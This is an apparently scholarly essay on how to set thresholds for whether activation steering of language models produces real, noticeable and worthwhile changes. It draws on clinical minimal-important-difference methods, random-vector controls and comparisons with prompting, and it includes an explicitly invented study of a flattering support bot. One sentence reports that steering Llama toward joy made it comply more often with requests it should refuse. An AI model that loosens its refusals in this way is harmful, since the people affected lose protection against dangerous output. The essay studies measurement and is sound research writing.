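The right threshold depends on whether a developer claims that steering made one particular reply less sycophantic or that it makes the model less sycophantic on average. A mean shift of 3 points is above the 1.2-point threshold for means, so it would be good evidence for the claim about averages. Requiring means to shift by 24.8 points, the threshold for single replies, would reject almost every steering vector. A 3-point change in a single reply can't be distinguished from noise, so applying the 1.2-point threshold to single replies would count a lot of noise as real change.

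The 1.2-point threshold accounts only for measurement noise, so it applies only to claims about those 400 prompts. A claim about other prompts must also account for steering working better on some prompts than on others. Noise gives the individual changes an SD of $\sqrt{2} \times 8.9 = 12.6$ points. If the true effect also varies between prompts, with an SD of 15 points, the combined SD is $\sqrt{12.6^2 + 15^2} = 19.6$ points, and the threshold for the mean change rises to $1.96 \times 19.6/\sqrt{400} = 1.9$ points.

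### Which variation to count

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a mean score over $n$ questions into the same two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

Here $x$ is a question's expected score, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the score when the model answers that question repeatedly with different random seeds. Averaging several replies to each question reduces only $\sigma^2$. In the imagined test, four replies per question would lower the threshold from 1.9 to 1.6 points, but no number of replies could bring it below about 1.5.

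The noise also depends on which parts of the measurement are repeated. If the judge scores the same reply twice with a reliability of 0.95, the MDC for one reply is 12.4 points. If the model writes a new reply each time, the scores agree less, and a reliability of 0.8 gives the MDC of 24.8 points calculated above. If the wording of the prompt changes as well, the reliability might drop to 0.6, which would raise the MDC to 35.1 points. This highest figure is probably the closest to what users experience, because they word their questions in their own way and get a fresh reply.

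Wording can change a measured effect by far more than the usual error bars suggest. In the answer-letter tests by Gao and colleagues, the effect averaged over their vectors for four models was 4.63 under the original answer key (95% interval 4.59 to 4.67). Across all six keys, the average effect on the intended meaning has a standard deviation of about 2.1. The interval is narrow because it reflects variation between test items and treats the answer key as fixed.

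Adding rewordings of existing questions to a test also provides less information than adding the same number of new questions, because versions of one question tend to get similar scores. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this similarity. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

Some researchers set the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable token and repeated runs nearly agree. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. At temperature zero, a model that would have answered a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time always scores 1, and one that would have been right 40% of the time always scores 0. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions.

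A reliable judge can still be wrong, because one that makes the same mistakes every time has an SEM of zero, and a noise threshold can't detect those mistakes. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared an automatic judge of steered replies with three human raters. It measured the judge's accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of a category's cases that a classifier finds with the share of its labels for that category that are correct. The study required an average F1 of 0.80 across categories, and the judge reached 0.56.

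A threshold set as a fraction of an SD depends on the mix of prompts. If scores have an SD of 10 on a set of similar prompts and 30 on a varied set, half an SD is 5 points on the first set and 15 on the second. Equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is negligibly small, have the same problem when their margin is a fraction of the SD. The SEM is steadier because a wider mix of prompts raises both the SD and the reliability, which have opposite effects on the SEM.

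### Effect sizes from repeated runs

Cohen's $d$ divides the difference between two means by an SD, and the choice of SD can change $d$ greatly. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) compared language models solving permutation puzzles on their own and with an exact solver. GPT-4o's accuracy on the harder puzzles rose from 28.3% to 89.7% with the solver. They ran each condition three times at temperature zero, and the accuracies had an SD of 1.8 points without the solver and 1.2 with it. Dividing the gain of 61.4 points by a pooled SD of 1.5 gives a $d$ of about 40. Cohen called a $d$ of 0.8 large, and every model they tested had a $d$ above 30.

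When calculated with SDs across individual puzzles instead, the same gain has a $d$ of about 1.6, which is still a very large effect. Each puzzle scores 0 or 1, so at an accuracy of $p$ the SD is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 45 points when $p$ is 28.3%. Guo and colleagues warn against reading the values above 30 as conventional effect sizes, because their three runs differ only through small irregularities in the servers' computation. If repeated runs agreed exactly, the SD across runs would be zero and $d$ would be infinite.

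The mistake matters more when effects are small. When Guo and colleagues only encouraged GPT-4o to reason longer, its accuracy rose from 28.3% to 29.1%. This gain of 0.8 points has a $d$ of 0.46 if we use the SD of repeated runs, where half an SD is 0.9 points, but a $d$ of only 0.02 if we use the SD across puzzles, where half an SD is 22.5 points. A steering paper that repeats its test a few times on fixed prompts could make a trivial shift look substantial in the same way.

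### What random vectors do to the score

Repeating a test without steering shows how much the score varies on its own. But adding any vector disturbs the model, which may change the score regardless of the vector's direction. Researchers can measure this effect by adding vectors in random directions, then use the spread of the resulting score changes as a noise threshold specific to steering.

In *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026) asked three models that take both images and text to answer Yes or No to whether the patient in each of 624 chest X-rays had pneumonia. They built one steering vector from statements about pneumonia, one from X-rays with and without it, and one from phrases that only affirm or deny. They compared each vector with 20 random vectors at the same layer and strength.

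On MedGemma, a Google model, the vector from pneumonia statements raised the F1 score from 0.58 to 0.87, and so did the vector from plain affirmations and denials, which had nothing to do with pneumonia. On a second model, CheXOne, the results for all three vectors fell within or near the range for random vectors, and on MedGemma the results for two of the three overlapped or nearly overlapped with that range. The comparison even favored the intended vectors, because Farina and colleagues had chosen the layer and strength that worked best for each.

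MedGemma's pneumonia-statement vector produced a gain above the random range, but that gain was measured at a fixed cut-off between Yes and No. When the researchers chose the best cut-off for each condition on separate images, the unsteered model scored 0.891 and the steered one 0.885, so the vector was no more useful for diagnosis than moving the cut-off.

Only the third model, NV-Reason, kept a clear gain after this adjustment, from 0.769 to 0.862 with the statements and 0.873 with the images. But its starting score was no better than a model would get by answering Yes every time, since 390 of the 624 images show pneumonia.

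#### Equal size, different comparisons

The shift from an unintended vector varies between models. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied function vectors, which researchers build by averaging activations from prompts that demonstrate a task correctly. They added each vector to the model's activations on prompts with scrambled demonstrations and scored how far the model moved toward the right answer. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means as much improvement as copying in the activations from a correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one.

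The intended vector scored 0.824 on English-to-Spanish translation in Llama, while four comparison vectors of equal size scored between −0.316 and 0.085. The intended vector scored 0.544 on changing present tense to past in Qwen. A random vector scored 0.175 on that task, but three other vectors scored higher than the intended one, between 0.612 and 0.665. Two of them came from the difference between correct and scrambled prompts for the same task, so their success is not very surprising. The third was a function vector for a different task, which makes it hard to argue that the intended vector worked because of what it represents.

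Qwen's vector scored three times as high as a random vector but lower than a vector for the wrong task. It was 77 times as large as the typical difference between activations on correct and scrambled prompts, and when Shih and colleagues shrank it to that size, its score fell to 0.007. Researchers who need such large vectors have even more reason to run several kinds of comparison. Shih and colleagues used only one random vector, which can't show how much scores vary among random vectors.

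In other settings, random directions do almost nothing. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane to control refusal. When the plane was made of two random directions, the rotation had little or no effect in five of six models. Because the effect of random directions varies, researchers have to measure it for each model and method.

#### Equal disturbance instead of equal size

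Two vectors of equal length may disturb a model to very different degrees because the model is more sensitive in some directions than in others. Luo and colleagues therefore matched their controls by off-target disturbance. They measured how much each vector changed the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They then rescaled every vector until the divergence was between 0.09 and 0.11.

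The researchers used this method to test a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. The vector moved the logit difference by an average of 4.23 over 128 questions. They compared the vector with three families of 320 control vectors.

| Control vectors | Shift that 95% of them stay below | Controls that beat the intended vector |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random mixtures of the eight main directions in which activations vary | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
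| The intended recipe, with the two sides of each example pair swapped at random | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The fully random directions shifted the score by 1.12 on average, which is 26.5% of the intended vector's effect. If the model responded in proportion to the vector, these shifts would average about zero, because a random vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. The average shift of 1.12 seems to come from disturbing the model at all, regardless of direction. Gao and colleagues subtract such an average, taken over five random vectors, from their steering effects. This subtraction corrects the estimate, but a threshold also has to allow for the spread around the average.

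The mean effect met the strict standard that Luo and colleagues had set in advance when compared with the first two families, but not when compared with the swapped pairs. The swapped pairs are an unusual control because random swapping often leaves the vector pointing in much the same direction, so the test partly compares the intended vector with near-copies of itself. A quarter of the swapped-pair vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the intended one, where 1 means an identical direction, and all four that beat it were above 0.8.

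Across all the controls, vectors with a similarity of only about 0.3 to the intended one produced 73% of its effect. Outperforming random directions is evidence that direction matters, but many other directions might have done nearly as well as the intended one.

The number of random control vectors limits how strict the test can be. If none of $B$ random vectors beats the intended one, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$. Luo and colleagues wanted a p-value below 0.01 after correcting for three families. Their first attempt used 100 vectors, which could give a corrected p-value no lower than 3/101, or about 0.03. They needed at least 299. The X-ray study used twenty vectors, which allow a p-value as low as 1/21, or 0.048, for one comparison. Twenty is enough to identify a steering vector that does no better than a random one, but too few to establish success across nine combinations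 of model and vector.

### Detectable and important

The main objection to all these thresholds is that noise determines what researchers can detect, which may have little to do with what matters. De Vet and colleagues raise this objection to the clinical versions. Norman and colleagues had attributed their half-SD finding to the limits of perception, since people can tell apart steps of about one part in seven. De Vet and colleagues argue that this makes half an SD a threshold of detection, and that patients may want more from a treatment than a barely noticeable difference. They also cite a comparison by Wyrwich in which the smallest important change was about one SEM in studies of asthma and other chronic diseases, but 2.3 to 2.6 SEMs in studies of back pain and similar complaints. Part of that gap probably comes from the definitions, because some of the back-pain researchers counted only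 a substantial improvement as important.

The objection is even stronger for means, because the threshold depends on the number of prompts. With 40,000 prompts instead of 400, the 1.9 points in the imagined test would fall to 0.19, so the threshold is just a significance test. A threshold from random vectors is less vulnerable to this objection, because adding prompts makes the estimate of each vector's effect more precise but doesn't make the effects more alike. The 2.35 logits in the SteerCheck experiment would therefore stay roughly the same.

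The best argument for noise thresholds is that nobody should claim a change that a repeat measurement or a random vector could easily have produced. *Minimal Clinically Important Difference of Scales Reported in Stroke Trials* goes further and requires any important difference to be at least as large as the MDC. That rule can oddly imply that patients need a bigger improvement because their questionnaire is imprecise. In the breast cancer study, slightly improved patients gained 9 points, but the rule would set the important difference to at least 25.8, the MDC for one patient. De Vet and colleagues have a better solution. They keep both numbers and use them to check whether the instrument is precise enough to detect an important change.

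A steering team that needs a gain of five points can do the same. The floor for a single reply is 24.8 points, too high to show such a gain, but the floor for the mean over 400 prompts is 1.9. About 60 prompts would lower the floor to five. If the floor is too high, the team should add prompts or find a steadier judge rather than change the five-point requirement. But if random vectors also move the score by five points, more prompts won't help. The team then needs a better vector or must drop the claim that the vector's meaning produced the change.

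## Thresholds from changes that people recognize

The five-point requirement in that example needs a basis other than measured noise. One possible basis is the judgment of the people the change is meant for. Suppose readers compare steered replies with the originals, and the pairs in which they call the steered reply a little less flattering typically differ by eight points on the judge's scale. Eight points is then roughly the size of a change that people recognize. Clinical researchers call this kind of outside judgment an anchor, and a threshold based on it anchor-based.

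### How patients' answers become a threshold

Flood, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Defining score interpretation thresholds for clinical outcome assessments*, trace the idea to the late 1980s. In 1989, Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt defined the minimal clinically important difference as the smallest difference in score that patients perceive as beneficial and that would justify changing their treatment, if side effects and cost allowed. Two years later, Jaeschke and colleagues dropped "clinically" because they wanted the patient, not the doctor, to make the judgment. Not everyone adopted the shorter name, minimal important difference, and Flood and colleagues counted 39 terms for such thresholds in 318 articles.

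In the usual procedure, patients fill in a questionnaire before treatment and again some weeks later. At the second visit they also rate how they have changed overall, choosing from options such as "much worse", "a little worse", "the same", "a little better" and "much better". The threshold is the average change in score among patients who chose "a little better". If five such patients gained 4, 7, 9, 10 and 15 points, the threshold is 9.

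This is the mean-change method, the most common one. A variant, the mean-difference method, subtracts the average change among patients who reported no change, which removes drift that affects everyone.

Researchers can also treat the score as a diagnostic test for whether a patient will report an improvement. Each cut-off correctly identifies some share of the patients who report improvement (its sensitivity) and correctly excludes some share of the others (its specificity). A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off, and researchers often pick the cut-off that maximizes the sum of the two.

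The predictive method fits a logistic regression instead:

$$\pi(c) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 c)}}$$

Here $\pi(c)$ is the probability that a patient whose score changed by $c$ points reports an improvement, and $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are coefficients fitted to the data. The threshold is the change at which $\pi(c)$ equals the share of all patients in the study who reported an improvement.

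These methods can give very different thresholds for the same patients. Zhang, Xi and Huang (2023), in *The anchor design of anchor-based method to determine the minimal clinically important difference*, reviewed 340 anchor-based studies. One of them, on patients with a compressed spinal cord in the neck, used the SF-36, a general health questionnaire. The threshold for its physical health score was 5.4 points by mean change, 9.6 by mean difference and 4.1 by the ROC curve. Across all the studies that reported a threshold for this score, thresholds ranged from 2 to 17.4 points.

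Some of that spread is legitimate, since patients with different diseases may want different things, but some comes from what researchers choose to count as improvement. *How is the minimal clinically important difference established in health-related quality* (Mouelhi, Jouve and colleagues, 2020), a review of 47 studies, lists some that start from "a little better" and one that required "completely recovered" or "much improved", which is hardly a minimal change.

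Patients' answers to the anchor question also have to correlate with the changes in their scores. If patients answered at random, the "a little better" group would have the same average change as everyone else, but the mean-change method would still produce a plausible-looking threshold. Zhang and colleagues recommend a correlation above 0.3, and other researchers want at least 0.5. Of the 340 studies, 165 didn't check the correlation.

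Zhang and colleagues also advise against taking the anchor from the questionnaire under study, because the anchor would then not be an outside judgment. The same problem arises in steering if a judge model both scores two replies and decides whether they differ "a little", because the threshold then only describes how the judge uses its own scale.

### A threshold for mood

Anvari and Lakens (2021), in *Using Anchor-Based Methods to Determine the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*, brought the method from medicine into psychology to find how far a mood score must move before people say they feel different. Their 775 participants, Dutch students and British adults recruited online, rated ten positive and ten negative emotions from 1 to 5 twice, two or five days apart. The second time, they also said whether they felt much less positive than before, a little less, the same, a little more or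 much more, and answered the same question about negative emotions.

| Answer about positive emotions | People | Mean change in score | Change relative to "the same" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less positive | 23 | −0.71 | −0.53 |
| A little less positive | 160 | −0.58 | −0.39 |
| The same | 264 | −0.18 | 0 |
| A little more positive | 281 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Much more positive | 47 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

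People who said they felt a little more positive had raised their scores by only 0.08 points on average. But scores fell among people who said they felt the same, probably because people tend to give higher ratings the first time they answer such questions. Anvari and Lakens therefore used the difference between the two groups' mean changes, which gives a threshold of 0.26 points. The threshold for feeling a little less positive was 0.39. For negative emotions, the thresholds were 0.21 for feeling a little less negative and 0.33 for feeling a little more negative. It took a smaller change for people to report feeling better than to report feeling worse, so a threshold for increasing a behavior may not suit decreasing it.

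The anchor was decent but not excellent, correlating with the change in score at 0.47 for positive emotions and 0.42 for negative ones. A person who compares two days accurately should draw on both equally, but the answers about positive emotions correlated at 0.37 with the second day's mood and not at all with the first day's, so people were partly reporting how they felt at the moment. Anvari (2023), in *Validity of the Anchor in Estimating the Smallest Subjectively Experienced Difference*, found a similar pattern among 903 people after a single day. Asking about the change before or after the mood questionnaire made little difference.

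The threshold is also an average over people whose scores changed by widely varying amounts. Among those who felt the same, individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.57, about twice the 0.26 difference between their average change and that of the "a little more" group. A gain of 0.26 in one person's score is therefore poor evidence that they feel different.

Anvari and Lakens warn researchers not to adopt their numbers for other measures and populations. Their 0.26-point threshold is 6.5% of the distance from 1 to 5, so it is easy to convert to any other scale. But it concerns people's own moods, and nothing suggests that readers need the same 6.5% change to recognize a difference in a text's tone.

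Their suggestion for things that don't change over time is more useful here. To find a threshold for facial attractiveness, they propose having participants rate many faces one at a time and then say, for pairs of faces, whether one is a little or much more attractive. The threshold is the average difference in rating for pairs in which one face is judged a little more attractive. Participants see both faces at once, so they don't have to rely on memory. The same design works for comparing two replies to one prompt.

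### Thresholds that depend on the treatment

A fair threshold for judging treatments shouldn't depend on the treatment in the study that produced it. Vach and Saxer (2024), in *Anchor-based minimal important difference values are often sensitive to the distribution*, tested whether the usual methods meet this condition. They simulated patients for whom a given change in score always had the same chance of producing each answer, such as "a little better". Only the distribution of changes varied, with averages of 0, 2, 4 or 6 points and several spreads. They ran 1,000 simulated studies of 123 patients each for every combination of average and spread.

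The thresholds should have stayed the same as the mean change rose from 0 to 6, but mostly they didn't. The table gives the approximate range of average thresholds over that rise.

| Method | Changes with an SD of 2 | Changes with an SD of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ROC curve and predictive | under 1 to over 5 | under 2 to 4 |
| Mean change | 0 to 4 | 0 to 1.5 |
| Adjusted predictive | 1 to 4.5 | 2 to 3 |
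| Change at which half report improvement | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The mean difference held fairly steady as the average change rose, but it varied between 1 and 4 points, mainly with the spread.

For the mean-change method, the reason is easy to see. When a treatment works so well that nearly everyone gains about six points, the patients who say "a little better" have gained nearly six points too. For the predictive method it follows from the formula. Setting $\pi(c)$ equal to $p$, the share of patients who report an improvement, and solving for $c$ gives

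$$c = -\frac{\beta_0}{\beta_1} + \frac{1}{\beta_1}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term is the change at which half of patients report an improvement, which Vach and Saxer call MID50. The second term depends on the share of patients who improved. If MID50 is 2.5 points and $\beta_1$ is 0.5, the predictive threshold is 5.3 points when 80% of patients improved and −0.3 when only 20% did. With a threshold of −0.3, a patient who got slightly worse would count as improved.

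Deriving a threshold from strongly steered replies would therefore tend to give a high one, while using a weak vector would give a low one that the vector could pass more easily. MID50 avoids this because it depends only on the curve $\pi(c)$, as long as people keep translating score differences into answers in the same way. Vach and Saxer stop short of recommending it. Stability alone doesn't make a threshold useful, since one fixed at 10 points for every questionnaire would also be stable. They do suggest reporting $\pi(c)$ itself, since a change of twice MID50 might persuade 70% of patients or 90%, depending on how steep the curve is.

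Machine translation has a precedent for this kind of curve. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) asked how large a difference in an automatic score has to be before human raters also prefer the higher-scoring system. They used 6,530 pairs of translation systems that people had evaluated. On BLEU, an old score that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, people agreed with the ranking 80% of the time when the systems differed by 2.34 points. On COMET-22, which uses a trained model, a difference of 0.56 gave the same agreement. BLEU never reached 90% agreement, however large the difference.

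These thresholds didn't always transfer either. A gain of 2 BLEU points meant about 90% agreement when one system was an improved version of the other, but about 55%, barely above chance, when different teams had built the two systems. A steered model and its unsteered original resemble the first case, but two different steering methods may not. Kocmi and colleagues describe their thresholds as differences that humans notice, which slightly overstates what they show, because raters' average scores can favor one system even if no single reader would spot the difference.

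### What readers saw in steered text

The closest thing to such data for steering comes from *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, by Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center. They steered a version of Llama 3 8B toward six emotions at eight strengths, from 0 (no steering) to 0.35, using 19 prompts, such as describing a typical day for a family in the 1980s. Ten people read the replies to each prompt, and the 190 participants gave more than 7,000 ratings in all. They rated each text from 0 to 7 on the intensity of each of the six emotions and on how comprehensible it was. An automatic classifier scored the same texts from 0 to 1.

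| Target emotion | Readers, no steering | Readers, strongest steering | Classifier, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | about 0.6 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | about 0.2 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | little or no change |

The results for surprise show that an effect can be statistically significant even when steering fails. Steering strength had a significant effect on surprise ratings (p < 0.001), yet texts steered toward surprise ended up seeming slightly less surprising. The test covered surprise ratings for all the texts, whatever emotion they were steered toward, and checked only for differences in the averages between strengths, so a fall counted as much as a rise. Diallo and colleagues interpret the result correctly and claim success only for the other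 five emotions.

Readers saw a clear 2.2-point rise in anger, but the classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2. Its disgust score for the same texts rose from 0.2 to just above 0.5. The classifier's emotion scores must sum to 1, so more disgust leaves less room for anger, whereas readers could and did rate both highly.

It is hard to set one classifier threshold for all emotions, because each 0.1 on the classifier's scale went with about 1.5 points of perceived anger but only about 0.5 points of perceived disgust. A team that required a classifier gain of 0.3 would reject anger steering that readers could easily see. The correlation between classifier scores and readers' ratings was 0.76 for anger over the eight strengths, but it doesn't reveal this problem because it measures whether the scores rise together, regardless of how far each one rises.

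#### A conversion without a threshold

One can use these data to convert steering strengths and classifier scores into perceived intensity, but not to find a minimal important difference, because nobody asked the readers whether two texts differed or whether a difference mattered. Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15, since texts become harder to follow beyond it. At full strength, the comprehensibility of the disgusted texts fell from 5.83 to 2.77. At 0.15, anger rises by 0.7 points and fear by 1.3, but we don't know whether a reader would notice a change of 0.7 points on a scale of 0 to 7.

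*From Attribution to Action* (2026) classifies an evaluation of emotion steering as a test of whether users can detect the effect, and objects that it doesn't show whether steering helps anyone perform a task or make a decision. The objection is right, but the ratings in the German study don't even establish that most readers detected the effect, since an average can rise by 0.7 points because a few readers saw a big difference.

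Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, came closer by showing raters two texts at once. Five of the paper's own authors served as raters. Each judged 200 pairs, picking the text that expressed the target emotion more strongly. Some pairs compared different methods, and others different strengths of one method. The raters separated the methods less sharply than GPT-4o did.

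The raters, however, had to choose one text even when they saw no difference, which makes win rates hard to interpret. If raters see a real difference in 20% of pairs and guess in the rest, the stronger text wins 60% of the time. It could also win 60% of the time if raters saw a difference in every pair but disagreed about which text was stronger.

### A study that would give a threshold

An imaginary company has a support bot that flatters customers. It also has a steering vector that makes the bot's replies less flattering, and a judge model that scores flattery from 0 to 100. The company wants to know how many points the score must fall before customers recognize the change. All the figures in this example are invented.

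1. The company recruits 100 of its customers, because its engineers have read too many of the bot's replies to be typical. It fixes the question in advance: compared with reply A, is reply B much less flattering, a little less, no different, a little more or much more?
2. It takes 100 prompts and makes six pairs for each. Reply A is always unsteered. Reply B uses one of five steering strengths or, in the sixth pair, is simply a second unsteered reply. This last pair shows how often people report a difference that steering didn't cause.
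3. Every pair goes to five customers, in random order and with the two replies on random sides of the screen (the answers are recoded afterwards). Each customer sees 30 pairs, which makes 3,000 answers.
4. The judge model scores each reply several times, and the company averages the scores. Random errors in the judge's scores would otherwise flatten the curve in step 6.
5. The company checks that the answers track the score differences. The correlation is 0.55, which is good enough to go on.
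6. It fits the logistic curve, counting "a little less" and "much less" as a recognized reduction.

| Fall in the judge's flattery score | Customers who find reply B less flattering |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 14% |
| 5 points | 26% |
| 10 points | 43% |
| 12 points | 50% |
| 20 points | 77% |
| 30 points | 94% |

MID50 is 12 points. The other three methods give different thresholds from the same data. Pairs that customers called "a little less" flattering differ by 14 points on average, which is the mean-change threshold. Pairs they called "no different" differ by 5 on average, so the mean-difference threshold is 9. The predictive threshold is 10.4, given that 44% of all answers reported a reduction. The company should use 12, because the other three thresholds would have changed if it had tested stronger or weaker vectors, and it should publish the whole curve.

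At a fall of five points on the curve, 26% of customers find the reply less flattering. But 14% would say the same when comparing two ordinary replies, so only 12 customers in 100 are responding to the change. A five-point requirement is too low if the aim is for customers to notice.

The company should calculate an interval around the 12-point threshold by resampling both customers and prompts, because answers from the same person or about the same prompt resemble each other. Anchor-based thresholds tend to be imprecise. Even with 281 people in their "a little more positive" group, Anvari and Lakens had an interval from 0.17 to 0.36 around their estimate of 0.26. The company should also repeat part of the study with a different vector and new prompts. If a 12-point fall then convinces only 30% of customers, the judge is probably measuring something that customers don't regard as flattery,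 and the threshold applies only to the first vector.

The 12 points apply to a pair of replies, not to an average over many prompts. An average can hide that some replies changed a lot and others did not change at all.

### Noticing and mattering

The oldest objection to anchor-based thresholds is that a change can be noticeable without being important. Flood and colleagues report that some specialists in patient questionnaires would drop the term "minimal important difference" for this reason. The 1989 definition required a benefit large enough to justify a change in treatment, and a question about feeling "a little better" covers only part of that requirement. Anvari and Lakens were careful to call their own estimate the smallest subjectively experienced difference.

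The imaginary company could deal with this by also asking customers, for example, whether the difference would affect which reply they would rather receive. If it takes a difference of 20 points for half of them to say yes, the company has one threshold for changes that customers notice and a higher one for changes that affect their preference. It should use the one that fits the claim it wants to make.

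Differences are also easier to see side by side than in ordinary use, where a customer gets one reply with nothing to compare it to. A threshold based on paired texts is therefore probably too low to support a claim that users will notice the change. But it can be too high for people who talk to the same bot every day, since they may notice a tendency that no single pair reveals.

Readers also disagree with each other. In the German study, agreement between individual readers, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.43 for disgust, 0.24 for sadness and 0.05 for surprise. Averages over ten readers were much steadier, at 0.71 or above for every emotion except surprise. Averaging helps to estimate a mean, but the disagreement is real, and a single threshold hides it. MID50 is roughly the median of people's personal thresholds, so about half of them need a bigger change. If the company wants 80%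 of its customers to see the difference, it needs a change of about 21 points, according to the curve. The threshold also depends on who the readers are. Diallo and colleagues admitted only people who had passed a test of recognizing emotions in text, and a less perceptive audience might need stronger steering.

The most serious problem is that people can miss changes that harm them. A customer who enjoys flattery may not recognize it, and a reader who doesn't know the right date can't tell when an edited model gives the wrong one. People can also miss rare failures. If steering raises the rate of dangerous replies from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, a reader who sees 30 steered replies has about a 9% chance of seeing a dangerous one. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that steering Llama 3.1 8B toward joy made it more likely to comply with requests it should refuse, which someone rating the texts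 for joy would have had no reason to suspect.

For changes like these, the anchor should be an event instead of an impression. Medicine has a few examples. Of the 41 anchor-based studies that Mouelhi and colleagues reviewed, 5 used clinical anchors, such as a patient's weight or a standard grade of how well the patient can function. Zhang and colleagues prefer objective anchors where they exist, because memory and mood don't distort them. A team working on sycophancy could record whether users who start with a false belief still hold it after the conversation, then find how far the judge's score has to fall before noticeably fewer of them do. The team would still have to decide how large a reduction in that number is enough.

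## Thresholds from simple alternatives, costs and theory

One way to set a threshold is to compare the effect of steering with what the team could achieve without it. Suppose a vector leads 8% of users to drop a false belief, but a line in the prompt telling the model to correct mistakes politely leads 20% to do so. The team would then have no reason to use the vector, even if its effect is far above the noise and easy to notice. A threshold can also be based on whether the change's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, or on the effect size that a scientific claim implies.

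### What a prompt already achieves

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared steering with prompting on 500 concepts. They tried to make two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, work a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge into their replies to ordinary requests. A judge model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($C$), how well it related to the request ($I$) and how fluent it was ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

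$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

The overall score is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. A fluent and relevant reply that only partly includes the concept scores 1.5, and one that ignores the concept scores 0.

For each concept, the researchers tried only one prompt but 14 steering strengths. The prompt was an instruction about the concept, written by a language model and placed before the request. The researchers
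 chose the strength that worked best on five requests and scored it on five others.

| Method | How it works | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instruction before the request | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Light fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Direction trained on replies that contain the concept | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
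| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | One feature from a network that splits activations into many features | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

Difference in means is essentially the same method as CAA, and its score would have to almost quadruple to match prompting. Prompting scored about 50% higher on the larger model than on the smaller one, while the other methods in the table scored about the same or worse. A threshold based on prompting therefore has to be measured separately for each model, and it will probably rise as models get better at following instructions.

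### Newer methods against the same prompts

By 2026 the best steering methods had caught up with prompting on this score. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt changes a model's activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. They trained a small gate to set the steering strength for each token, so that the activations resemble those produced by a successful prompt. A-PSR, the version that does this at every layer, scored 0.871 against prompting's 0.731 on the 2B model, and 1.120 against 1.075 on the 9B model.

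A-PSR's lead over prompting on the 9B model is 0.045 on a scale of 0 to 2. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the prompting test on that model and reported a score of 1.079, with a standard deviation of 0.23. If that standard deviation is across concepts, and A-PSR's scores vary about as much, the standard error of the difference over 500 concepts is about 0.015. The lead is then probably real, but a team that can write a prompt instead may want a gain of more than 0.045 points before it trains a gate for every layer. The lead on the 2B model is larger, but the steered replies were noticeably less relevant to the request.

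In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked at this trade-off more closely by running a set of tests called SteerScope on 23 methods. The table gives some of their results for 50 concepts on Gemma 2 2B, as changes from the unsteered model on scales of 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
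| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR gains 0.36 points more than the written prompt on the concept and loses 0.37 points more on relevance. Yang and colleagues also averaged eleven measures of side effects. On both Gemma models, any activation steering method that put more of the concept into the replies than the written prompts did also did more damage on this average. The average weights every measure equally, so a team that cares more about some measures than others could rank the methods differently. But the fixed template, a ready-made instruction with the concept filled in, takes about as little effort as prompting can, and it still gained more than ReFT-r1 or difference in means.

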